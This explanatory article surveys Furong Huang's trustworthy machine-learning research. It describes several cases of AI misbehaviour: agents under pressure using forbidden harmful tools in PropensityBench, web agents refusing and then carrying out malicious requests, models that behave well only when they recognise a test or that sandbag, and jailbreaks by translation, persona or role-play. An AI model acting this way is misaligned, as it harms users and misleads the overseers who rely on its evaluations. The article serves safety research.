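# Furong Huang's research program on trustworthy machine learning at the University of Maryland

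## What Furong Huang means by trustworthy machine learning

Furong Huang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. Her research group studies how machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, go wrong and how to make them dependable. She came to the United States from China in 2010 for a doctorate, with a background in electrical engineering. In the University of Maryland interview *Furong Huang Builds AI Systems Designed to Act Reliably*, she recalls that she had never heard of machine learning until her advisor suggested a course in it. According to her ICLR conference biography, *Furong Huang*, she finished at UC Irvine in 2016 and spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. She has been at Maryland since 2017. She was promoted to associate professor with tenure in 2024,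 according to the university's *UMD Announces Promotions for Computer Science Faculty Members*. Her work has moved from unsupervised learning (finding structure in unlabeled data) to reinforcement learning (training an agent through rewards), and more recently to generative AI and robotics.

Huang's University of Maryland faculty page describes the aim of her work as systems that are reliable, interpretable and aligned with human values, as well as high-performing.

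| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy machine learning | Research on making learned systems dependable as well as accurate, covering robustness, safety, fairness and interpretability | Checking that a skin-cancer classifier works as well on dark skin as on light |
| Stress test | A deliberate attempt to make a system fail, in order to measure its weaknesses | Rewording a forbidden request a thousand ways and counting the refusals |
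| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use | A pedestrian detector that learned from daytime footage runs at night |
| Adversarial perturbation | A small change to an input, chosen to make a model err | A few altered pixels turn the label "cat" into "dog" |
| Policy | The rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes | A robot vacuum turns left whenever its bumper touches a wall |
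| Alignment | Making a model's behavior follow people's intentions, preferences and values | Teaching a chatbot to admit when it does not know |
| Reward model | A model trained on human preferences that scores another model's output | Of two summaries, the one readers liked better gets the higher score |
| Training-time alignment | Alignment that changes the model's weights (its learned numbers) before use | Further training on thousands of rated answers |
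| Test-time alignment | Alignment that steers a model while it generates, leaving its weights unchanged | A reward model re-ranks the possible next words as a chatbot writes |
| Jailbreak | A prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its training taught it to refuse | Wrapping the request in a piece of fiction |
| False refusal | A model's refusal of a harmless request that looks harmful | Declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program |
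| Data poisoning | Corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves | Slipping in photos of junk food with captions that praise it as healthy |
| Backdoor | Hidden misbehavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present | A model answers normally until the prompt contains an odd code word |
| Watermark | A hidden signal in generated text or images that a detector can recognize | A pattern in a picture that the eye misses and software finds |
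| Propensity | How often a model chooses a harmful action when one is available, as distinct from its ability to carry it out | An agent able to delete the logs does so in 3 runs out of 100 |

### From guarantees to adaptation

In 2022 MIT Technology Review put Huang on its list of innovators under 35 for Asia Pacific. The accompanying profile, Innovators Under 35's *Furong Huang*, is written in the third person, so the wording may not be hers. In the profile, trust means safe and efficient decisions in settings that are new to the system, without human supervision. One example is knowledge transfer between a patrol robot with GPS sensors and another with only cameras.

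The profile ends with Huang's more ambitious hope, which was to design neural networks that guarantee robustness, fairness and privacy before training begins, instead of patching security and privacy problems as people uncover them. She wanted to do this with spectral methods (mathematics built on the eigenvalues of matrices). The guarantee would belong to the architecture and hold whatever data the network later saw. This would be difficult, because whether a model treats two groups alike usually depends on who is in the data.

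Two years later, Huang's emphasis had shifted. On May 14, 2024, she and two of her doctoral students, Souradip Chakraborty and Mucong Ding, took questions on Reddit, and the college published an edited version as *Computer Science Assistant Professor Furong Huang Answers Questions About Artificial Intelligence*. One scientist asked how a system that learns to sound plausible could ever be trustworthy. Huang conceded that some people call this work a cat-and-mouse game, because an attacker can adapt to every improvement. She mentioned research into how much robustness is possible, then said, "I believe in defending against dynamic adversaries with adaptability." In the same session, she said that agents must be "very safe" before anyone deploys them. The two answers are in slight tension, because if attackers keep adapting, testing before deployment can only show that an agent is safe against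 the attacks testers have thought of so far.

Another questioner asked whether ethics and sustainability get in the way of efficiency and robustness. Huang answered that accuracy sometimes trades off against fairness, robustness or efficiency, so researchers should look at the Pareto frontier of all the measures that matter. A model is on the Pareto frontier when no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose model A correctly labels 95% of clean images and 60% of adversarially perturbed ones, model B 90% and 80%, and model C 88% and 75%. B beats C on both measures, so there is no reason to use C. A and B are both on the frontier, and the choice between them depends on how often the user expects an attack. Comparing models this way rules out options like C, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a hospital should give up for fairness.

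In a statement on her promotion that summer, Huang named robustness, efficiency and fairness as her current concerns. For future work, she listed generative AI, ways to detect AI-generated content, and models for teams of robots and people.

### Stress tests and alignment

By 2025 Huang had a scheme that covered most of her group's work. In her slide deck *Towards Generative AI Security: An Interplay of Stress-Testing and Alignment*, she starts by asking what safety means for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. She mentions the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and then proposes more realistic worries: jailbreaks, leaks of the hidden instructions a company gives its model, excessive refusals that deny people service, and poisoned training data. Excessive refusal is an unusual entry in a list of security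 failures, and including it means that a chatbot cannot score well by refusing everything.

On one slide, Huang puts "Stress Testing is the KEY!" next to Sun Tzu's saying about knowing yourself and your enemy. In her version, knowing the enemy means measuring a model's weaknesses by attacking it, and knowing yourself means building defenses. Her abstract for a September 5, 2025 talk, circulated by Gu (2025) in *Agentic AI Frontier Online Seminar*, describes the same pairing, with hallucination (a model's false or misleading output), jailbreaking and poisoning as the weaknesses to look for.

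Alignment is the other half of what Huang means by trustworthy, and she treats it as broader than safety. She compares the problem to a genie who grants a wish as spoken, not as meant. The UMD Huang Lab's fall 2025 course slides divide alignment into training-time alignment, labeled "preemptive", and test-time alignment, labeled "adaptive". A question beside the first label raises whether training-time alignment compromises usability.

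Huang gives three reasons for working at test time. First, people want conflicting things from a model, and retraining a copy with billions of parameters for each set of preferences is expensive. One model can serve many users if something steers it as it writes. Second, fixed defenses are unreliable, because safety training generalizes poorly to attacks it did not cover and small changes in wording get past filters. Third, developers already spend extra computation at the moment of use to make models more capable, by letting them reason longer or search among answers, and she argues that some of that computation should go to security.

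The final part of the scheme, which complicates the rest, is that attackers can exploit alignment, even though it is meant to make models safer. A model that learns from human preferences will also learn from preferences that someone has corrupted.

This summarizes the group's papers well, but it claims more than the evidence supports when it describes a cycle in which attacks expose a weakness and alignment then repairs it, because "adaptive" is used in two senses. Most of the test-time methods on the slides adapt to what a user wants or improve how a model processes images. AegisLLM, a system in which several copies of a language model check one another's inputs and outputs, is the one designed to adapt to attackers, which is what Huang meant by the word on Reddit.

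### Distribution shift as the common thread

Much of the group's older work concerns image classifiers, and its connection to chatbots and jailbreaks is not obvious. Two of Huang's doctoral students argued in their 2025 dissertations that the work belongs in one program. An (2025), in *Building Reliable AI Under Distribution Shifts*, organizes it around distribution shift. Zhu (2025), in *The Many Faces of Generalization*, organizes it around generalization, a model's ability to do well on data it did not train on. The dissertations share three chapters, so they partly describe the same papers.

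One shared chapter comes from the older, more mathematical side. Image classifiers often do better when they are invariant, meaning that they give the same answer for a picture and, say, a rotated copy. To help choose which transformations to build in, An, Zhu and their co-authors proposed a measure called the sample covering number, which is the size of the smallest subset of a dataset from which the chosen transformations can approximately rebuild the whole. For example, if rotating 100 pictures nearly reproduces a dataset of 1,000, the other 900 add little new information, and a model that ignores rotation has less to learn. The team proved that a smaller covering number gives a tighter limit on how much worse an invariant model can do on new data than on its training data. In experiments on several image datasets, transformations with smaller covering numbers were associated with smaller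 gaps between training and test error.

An then studies the mismatch between training and use in other areas. A model that is fair in one population can become unfair in another, so An proposes a training method that tries to preserve fairness across populations. If fairness can be lost when the population changes, the 2022 hope of securing it before training is unlikely to be met by an architecture alone.

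In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt so that a language model can draw on them. An found that most of the models tested gave a significantly higher share of unsafe answers with retrieval than without, and that this could happen even when the documents were safe. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, was vulnerable in 7 of 16 risk categories on its own and in all 16 with retrieval. An's explanation is that the model's training did not prepare it for prompts full of retrieved text, which is a case of distribution shift.

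False refusals fit the same account. Safety training teaches a model a boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but the boundary turns out to be in the wrong place when the model is used. Zhu also links false refusals to jailbreaks in practice, since one text-generating framework produced both jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse.

The connection is weaker when there is an attacker. A jailbreaker searches for any input that works, whereas darkness is not chosen to defeat a pedestrian detector. The covering-number result applies to transformations the designer picks in advance, but the designer does not know which ones an attacker will use. Zhu's abstract lists distribution shift and adversarial manipulation as separate conditions under which generalization is needed.

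### Models that only appear safe

A model that passes its safety test but misbehaves elsewhere has failed to generalize, and the test no longer works as a warning. Open Philanthropy gave Huang $1 million for a one-year project on this problem, "FAKE-LLM: Knowledgeable Exploitation". TRAILS, a Maryland-based institute for trustworthy AI to which she belongs, announced the grant in *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*, which was online by November 2025. She was reacting to two trends: small changes of wording can turn a capable model's refusal into quiet compliance, and most safety tests cover only one language or a single exchange.

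Huang's team takes a request that a model refuses and changes how it is presented. They paraphrase it, assign the model a persona, spread the request over a long role-play, switch languages mid-conversation, or translate the request into another language and back. They also watch for what they call "policy slippage", where the model declines and then supplies most of the answer. Huang reports cases where a model refused a harmful request in English but allowed it after translation, and others where a model refused and then gave usable details "for education". The announcement gives no rates for these failures. The team plans to produce a multilingual, multi-turn test suite, methods to detect and prevent risky outputs, and guidance on keeping models safe after release.

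The project description does not separate two possible explanations for why a model behaves safely only some of the time. A model may refuse a request in English and comply in another language because its safety training was mostly in English. This is another case of distribution shift, and more varied training data might fix it. Or a model may behave well because it detects a test, but pursue something else when it thinks nobody is watching. The announcement mentions this too, including "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming. The translation failures support the first explanation but provide little evidence about the second. A test that supported the second would have to keep the request the same and change only the model's reasons to believe that someone is evaluating it. Huang acknowledges that many of the lapses expose gaps in evaluation as much as flaws in the models.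 Her stated goal of systems that "behave safely all the time, not only when watched" covers both cases.

Huang also does related work under other funding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has awarded $1.8 million to a team that includes Huang, Soheil Feizi of Maryland and Andrew Wilson of New York University for benchmarks of language-model robustness, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. In *Stronger Guardrails Needed to Maintain Safety of Future AI*, a December 2025 Maryland Today article about PropensityBench, a test of whether agents choose harmful tools, Huang spoke of asking what an AI "would do if given power".

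The interview about Huang's career dates from the spring of 2026. The department's news page, the University of Maryland's *Recent News & Accomplishments* (2026), lists it next to stories from April and early May. By then Huang's focus had become trustworthy agents, "digital or physical", and she wanted models to be interpretable and their actions to be predictable. Her group had recently opened a laboratory with robot arms, four-legged robots and mobile manipulators. One project sends a robot into an unmapped building, where it must use cameras and sensors to find its way and build up a picture of the place.

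Huang was most enthusiastic about the world model, which she defines as "a way to anticipate the consequences of actions." Given the present situation and a possible move, the model predicts what will happen next, so the agent can compare moves before making one. She wants such models to work with limited data. Many other researchers use the term for systems that generate images or video.

A good world model lets a robot predict what its own actions will do. It does not let the robot's owner predict what the robot will choose, which is what matters for trust. A robot that plans well over many steps could even be harder to predict than a simple one. A world model can still give people something to inspect, provided that they can read its predictions.

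Huang's work on robotics also takes up the 2022 theme of unseen environments. She and her Maryland colleague Tom Goldstein lead a household-robot project that uses Nvidia hardware. In Maryland Today's article *UMD Researchers Advance Robotics to Perform Complex Household Tasks*, she said the aim is robots that adapt to new places and tasks instead of relying on "narrowly programmed behaviors".

### An auction for safety

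All of this treats trust as a property of a system, but Huang has also studied why the companies that build these systems would pay for safety. "Instead of fighting AI companies, we let market forces work for us," she told Maryland Today in *UMD Research Sends AI Safety to Market*. The proposal appears in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024), on which Huang is the last author.

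They start with the ordinary minimum standard, where a regulator sets a compliance threshold and a model that falls short cannot go on the market. Reaching the threshold costs *p*. A company that values deployment at more than *p* will spend exactly that amount, since spending more earns it nothing, and a company that values deployment at less stays out of the market.

The auction adds a prize. Companies submit their models by a deadline, and the regulator rejects those below the threshold and pairs the rest at random. In each pair, the company with the more compliant model wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every company pays its bid, here the money spent on making its model compliant, whether or not it wins.

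How much should a company spend? Let *v* be the value it puts on the premium, and *F(v)* the share of competitors who value the premium less. If everyone follows the same strategy, *F(v)* is also the company's chance of winning its pairing. Bornstein and colleagues show that the best bid is

*b* = *p* + *v*·*F(v)* − ∫₀ᵛ *F(z)* d*z*

which is more than *p* for any company that puts some value on the premium. To see the size of the effect, take *p* = 0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1, with companies' total values spread evenly over that scale and premiums making up anything from none to half of the total. A company that values deployment at 0.6 and the premium at 0.2 would spend 0.50 under a minimum standard and come out 0.10 ahead. In the auction it spends about 0.555, wins a little over half the time, and comes out about 0.155 ahead on average. A company that values deployment at 0.48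 and the premium at 0.24 would stay out under the minimum standard. In the auction it expects to gain about 0.06, so it takes part.

The main results are gains of 20% in compliance and 15% in participation over the minimum standard. The team calculated both figures from its own formulas for two assumed distributions of company values, and no company or regulator took part. A separate simulation of 100,000 trials confirmed that a bidder does worse by departing from the recommended bid.

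The abstract describes the 20% as a rise in "compliance rates", but the paper's conclusion makes clear that it measures spending on compliance. If each improvement in safety costs more than the last, 20% more money may bring far less than 20% more safety. The gain also varies with the threshold. With evenly spread values, the formula puts average spending about 19% above the minimum when *p* is 0.25, and about 12% above it when *p* is 0.5. Participation barely changes when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to reach. The comparison is also uneven, because the auction awards a prize and the minimum standard does not. A flat subsidy for every model that passed would draw in more companies too, though it would give them no reason to exceed the threshold.

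The mathematics assumes that greater compliance costs a company more. To check this, the team trained image classifiers to recognize gender in face photographs and varied the share of images from a racial minority group, which were the expensive kind of data. As that share rose from 5% to 50%, a standard measure of unequal error rates between groups fell at every step, from 22.55 to 9.38. The experiment covers only one kind of cost and one measure of fairness, in a setting very different from chatbot safety.

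A harder assumption is that the regulator can measure safety. In the model, compliance is a single number, or several numbers combined into one, and the company and the regulator get matching scores because they test on data from the same distribution. Bornstein and colleagues compare this to testing N95 respirators, which must filter out at least 95% of airborne particles, something a laboratory can measure by counting particles. As proof that scoring is feasible for AI, they cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies by averaging experts' assessments. But several of the things it grades, such as how well a company prepares for extreme risks, describe the company and not the model it would submit.

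They leave a realistic evaluation protocol to future work, along with the case where the two sides' data differ. They suggest that companies give the regulator access to the model or its weights, and that audits and the threat of legal action would keep companies honest. Those measures address companies that lie about their models, but they don't help when a model passes the regulator's tests in English and fails in translation, which is the problem Huang's FAKE-LLM project is meant to study. The auction could make that problem worse. Under a minimum standard, a company that has learned to raise its score without making its model safer can stop at the passing mark, but a prize for the higher score gives it a reason to continue.

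## Testing and hardening agents that act

A simulated robot that has learned to walk reads its sensors many times a second, and its policy turns each reading into a movement. An attacker who changes only the readings, by adding a little noise, can cause a few bad steps that make the robot fall. Huang's group published three papers on this kind of attack between 2021 and 2024. Unlike data poisoning, these attacks begin after training has ended. In 2025 the group published two studies of agents built on language models, whose failures are less clear-cut.

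### Reinforcement learning under attack

All three papers start from the same problem. At each step the environment is in some true state *s*. The attacker sees it and shows the agent an altered version *ŝ*, which must stay within a fixed distance ε of the truth. Write π for the agent's policy, ν for the attacker's rule for choosing alterations, and *J*(π, ν) for the total reward the agent can expect when the two meet. The most robust policy solves

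max over π of [ min over ν of *J*(π, ν) ], with ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖ ≤ ε at every step

The inner part of the formula finds the attacker that leaves a given policy with the least reward. The outer part selects the policy for which that least reward is highest. The result holds only for the chosen ε and this kind of interference. It does not cover a sticker on a camera lens, for example, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

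Finding the strongest attack is the hard part. At each step, many earlier attacks chose the noise most likely to cause a bad action immediately. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) showed that this can miss the worst case, because an attacker who plans ahead can lead an agent through harmless-looking moves to a bad outcome. Other researchers had already trained attackers by reinforcement learning, but when the agent sees images, such an attacker has to learn to produce a whole image of noise at every step. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, divides the task between two components. One learns which action to push the agent toward, a choice among at most 18 in an Atari video game, and the other computes the noise. They proved that the best attacker of this form is as strong as any attacker within the noise limit.

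They tested PA-AD on eight Atari games and on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to hop, walk or run. In Pong, an agent that had been winning by the maximum 21 points lost by 21 under attack, while random noise of the same size had no effect. The attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary digital image cannot record a change that small, since one brightness level is about 0.004. The Pong result therefore shows how brittle the network is, but it is much weaker evidence of what an attacker could do to a real camera. The proof also does not guarantee that training will find the best attacker, and on one MuJoCo task, HalfCheetah, an older learned attack did more damage. PA-AD needs full access to the agent's policy, which developers have when testing their own systems.

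PA-AD's effect on agents that were supposed to be robust already matters more. On the Ant task, a four-legged figure hardened by an earlier method still earned a reward of 3,765 under the strongest attack then known. Under PA-AD it earned only 220, so its robustness had been limited to earlier attacks. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent against PA-AD instead, it earned 2,986, and the group has used PA-AD to measure robustness in the two papers since.

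Training this way is expensive, because the attacker needs practice runs of its own, which roughly doubles the data and computation. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, found a way to skip the attacker. For each state, their method, WocaR-RL, works out the set *A* of actions that permitted noise could trick the current policy into taking. It then estimates the worst-case value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s*:

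*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ *r* + γ · min over *a′* in *A*(*s′*) of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) ]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Replacing the minimum with the policy's own next action gives the ordinary estimate. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Without an attacker, both routes earn the same reward. But near the bomb, *A*(*s′*) includes the step onto it, so the worst-case value of that route drops sharply and the agent learns to keep its distance. The method also makes the policy hardest to sway in the states where a wrong action does the most harm.

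Computing *A* exactly is difficult, so the method uses a somewhat larger set, which makes the estimate pessimistic. A neural network then learns the values, so in practice they follow the trend of the real worst case but don't guarantee a lower bound. In MuJoCo's Walker task, the WocaR agent earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the agent trained against PA-AD, with about half the training data and time. The agent trained against PA-AD had learned to hop on one leg, perhaps because that suited its particular opponent, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. In the Atari game BankHeist, noise of up to three brightness levels cut an ordinary agent's score from 1,308 to 102 and the WocaR agent's from 1,220 to 754.

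Hardening also slightly lowered the agent's score on BankHeist when nobody attacked it. As an illustration of this trade-off with invented numbers, policy A scores 100 when unattacked and 20 under attack, while policy B scores 70 and 60. The max-min rule picks B because its worst score is 60, compared with 20 for A. If no attack comes, that choice gives up 30 points per episode. A has the higher average score as long as attacks occur in fewer than three of every seven episodes.

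An agent that can switch between A and B recovers most of the loss. Suppose it tries both equally for the first 100 of 1,000 episodes, then uses whichever earned more. With no attacks it averages 98.5, compared with 70 for B alone. Under constant attack it averages 58, two less than B. Switching helps less when attacks come and go unpredictably. If half the episodes are attacked at random, A averages 60 and B 65, so the agent learns to use B. To earn 80, it would have to know in advance which episodes the attacker will choose.

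Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a system on this idea in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, a few months before Huang argued for adaptability on Reddit. Their agent has a small set of policies, picks one at random at the start of each episode, and shifts the odds toward those that have earned more reward. They measure its performance by regret, the gap between the reward the agent earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same attacks. They proved that no efficient algorithm can always keep regret low relative to every possible policy, so they restrict the choice to a small set. During training, they repeatedly look for and add a policy that outperforms every policy already in the set against some attacker.

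With *K* policies, *H* steps per episode and at most 1 point of reward per step, the average regret after *T* episodes is at most 2*H*√(*K* log *K* / *T*), plus any loss from better policies missing from the set. This guarantee is loose, since for five policies and 800 episodes the first term alone allows a loss of about a fifth of the maximum reward. The agent did better in experiments, reliably finding its best policy within 800 episodes.

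The table gives average rewards on the four MuJoCo tasks, first without an attack and then under PA-AD. The top row comes from Sun and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues.

| How the agent trained | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 7,117 / −356 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| Against an older learned attacker | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 |
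| Against PA-AD | 3,449 / 2,521 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,579 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| Adaptive choice among five policies | 3,652 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

The HalfCheetah results resemble the invented example. Hardening lowered unattacked reward by about 1,000 points, and adaptive choice recovered nearly all of that loss. The large gain on Walker is harder to explain by switching alone, because the adaptive agent outperforms even an ordinarily trained agent when no attacker is present. The search for varied policies probably also found a better gait. On Hopper, the gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

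Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods. Liu and colleagues also constructed a problem with only two states and two actions in which a near-optimal set must contain at least 2^*H* policies, though on the MuJoCo tasks three policies were enough to beat the older methods. The learning period lasts several hundred episodes, which are easy to run in a simulator, but a real robot would fall over during some of them.

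### Web agents that stop refusing

Nobody can specify ε for a language model, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two phrasings of a request. There is also no clear limit to what an agent might do in a web browser. Testers therefore have to try cases and count the failures.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same ten malicious requests, three times each, as a standalone chatbot and as a web agent. The agent ran on OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, and used mock-ups of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. The chatbot refused all 30 times. The agent complied 14 times out of 30 and completed the harmful task 10 times. Sometimes it apologized and refused, then later carried out the request.

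To find the cause, the researchers added the agent's parts to the chatbot one at a time. Refusals fell from 30 to 28 when the user's goal also went into the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come from the developer. They fell to 22 when the model had to choose its actions one step at a time, and to 16 when it also received a running record of its actions and the pages it had seen. The platform also rewords the user's goal before passing it on, which can make a harmful request sound milder. Refusals rose back to 20 when the researchers turned this rewording off.

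Chiang and colleagues suggest that a goal in the system prompt is unlike anything in the model's safety training, which would make this another case of distribution shift. They also suggest that a model deciding on one click at a time can fail to account for the clicks' combined effect. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment is small. The evidence for the first step is two runs out of 30, and repeated runs of one request are not independent evidence. The parts also interact, since step-by-step action made no difference until the goal was in the system prompt. The overall difference, 0 against 14, is too large to attribute to chance variation between runs, but it comes from one model on one platform.

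### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents when nobody asks for harm, whereas the web agent had a malicious user. The agent has a legitimate job and two tools that could each complete it, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. In one scenario, the agent needs access to a system's logs, and the harmful tool gets it by forcing higher privileges. Because either tool would work, the choice is meant to reveal propensity rather than skill. The tools are simulated and only return text.

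But every call to the safe tool returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the system behind the tool and not in the agent's request. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

Then the pressure starts. Twelve messages arrive in order of severity, the first from automated systems and the last from executives or board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure:

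- a deadline that shrinks from months to under an hour
- mounting financial losses
- dwindling computing resources
- threats to replace the agent
- offers of more authority
- assurances that fewer and fewer people are checking what it does

An agent that gives up receives the next message. Each of the 979 scenarios is run under six kinds of pressure, giving 5,874 test cases that use 6,648 simulated tools. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, meaning attempts by an AI system to copy itself, gather resources or dominate other agents. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 human reviewers checked them.

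The score is the share of scenarios in which a model uses the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four domains. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2024 and 2025, so the results are for an earlier generation. The last column gives the results under pressure when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name but the warnings were unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
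|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The last column is the most troubling. Only a label had changed, and the agent still had a written warning about that exact tool, yet the two most cautious models became about four times as likely to use it. They seem to have relied heavily on the alarming name. When asked directly, the models answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules does not explain their behavior. More capable models were not reliably safer, although twelve models are too few to settle that question.

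The rise under pressure is hard to interpret because the model has only one round in which to use the harmful tool without pressure, but up to thirteen with it. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of unpressured runs. If it had the same independent chance in each of thirteen rounds, and pressure had no effect, it would use the tool in about 47% of runs, almost exactly its actual rate under pressure. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate, so something made its lapses more likely as the runs went on. For o3 it gives 25%, well above the actual rate, which suggests that its lapses were concentrated in a few scenarios. A control with twelve neutral reminders in place of the threats would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

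The percentages also apply only when the safe route stays blocked and the agent's superiors won't accept a refusal. They are useful for comparing models under the same pressure, but they don't estimate how often an agent would do harm in ordinary work.

### Muse Spark and tests that models recognize

Meta used the benchmark in early 2026 to test Muse Spark, a model that handles text, images, video and audio, before its public release that April. Maryland Today's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Muse Spark had a lower propensity for harmful actions than the leading models of the time, but it gives no scores and does not name the other models.

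Muse Spark did less well on Agentic Misalignment, a test of harmful conduct by agents in controlled settings, so a good result on one propensity test evidently does not carry over to another. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* lists its score as 47.7, where lower is safer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4.

The artificial settings are one reason to doubt all such scores. Sehwag and colleagues list the simulated tools as a limitation and suggest testing with real ones in a sealed-off environment. In the web-agent study, mock-up sites overstated both how often the agent refused and how often it completed harmful tasks. When Chiang and colleagues moved the agent to real sites, clear refusals dropped from 16 runs in 30 to 3, but completed harmful tasks also dropped, from 10 to 1, apparently because real pages were harder to operate.

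A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, as the FAKE-LLM announcement warned, or treat the scenario as a game and behave worse. A safe tool that fails every time while board members send increasingly desperate messages is a fairly strong sign that the scenario is a test. PropensityBench does not measure whether models recognize the test. One of its six kinds of pressure is called "Evaluation Awareness", but it concerns weakening oversight, and an agent can believe that nobody is checking its work without suspecting that the work is fake.

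In 2026, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. In a follow-up, Meta found signs that this awareness had affected behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch. They were mainly external tests with public materials, and PropensityBench, whose code is public, is the same kind of test. The low count is somewhat reassuring, but it includes only effects that Meta could detect. Meta acknowledges in its report that a sufficiently strategic model could make its results look credible, and that behavioral tests alone cannot rule this out.

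By July, the updated model's Agentic Misalignment score had fallen from 47.7 to 1.1, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). Its score on a test of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, had meanwhile risen from 29.3 to 55.1. Meta may have fixed the behavior, or the new model may be better at recognizing the test. Situational awareness alone does not produce good misalignment scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same awareness score, 54.5, and still scored 52.6 on misalignment. Only rerunning the same scenarios without the clues that reveal they are tests would show which explanation is right.

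## Aligning large models during training and during use

Alignment is needed to change the misbehavior that tests such as PropensityBench can reveal. Huang's group first studied a flaw in the standard way of aligning a model during training. From 2024 it also developed methods that steer a model as it generates text, and later a method that protects the model against attackers.

### Learning from preferences

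The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A base model, which already follows instructions reasonably well, writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers train a reward model that gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They fit the scores to people's choices using the rule

probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

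where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

Developers then update the language model to earn higher scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The weight of the penalty is β. The best balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

new probability of *y* = base probability of *y* × exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

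*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its base and reduces the influence of the reward. The group's main alignment methods all build on this formula.

A weakness of the pipeline is that training itself can cause distribution shift, because the model being trained also writes the responses that people rate. Suppose the early responses are all short and people prefer the longer ones. The reward model learns to score longer responses higher, so the updated model writes pages of padding, a kind of response that nobody has rated.

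Collecting new ratings after each update helps, but Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, pointed out a remaining error. Existing methods treat the collected data as fixed when they adjust the reward model. In fact, any change to the reward changes the policy, which then produces different data. PARL accounts for this by placing one optimization problem inside another:

- Upper level: choose the reward settings ν that best predict people's choices between behaviors produced by the policy π(ν).
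- Lower level: π(ν) is the policy that earns the most reward under the settings ν.

To improve ν, the algorithm has to calculate how the best policy would shift after a small change in the reward. This requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the policy.

The team tested PARL on simulated robots that walked, opened doors and pressed buttons. PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. At one point in training, a robot arm using PARL could open the door, while an arm using PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck. The teachers were simulated too, in place of humans. They knew the true reward, but the team made them short-sighted and prone to mistakes. Real people may be inconsistent in ways that the simulation left out.

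A matrix of that size is out of reach for a language model with billions of parameters. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, avoided it by solving the formula above for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( new probability of *y* / base probability of *y* ) + β log *Z*(*x*)

People's predicted choices depend only on differences between rewards, so the *Z* term cancels. The language model's own probabilities can then replace the reward model. For example, suppose training has made one response 8 times as likely as before and another half as likely. With β = 0.5, this implies an 80% chance that people prefer the first response.

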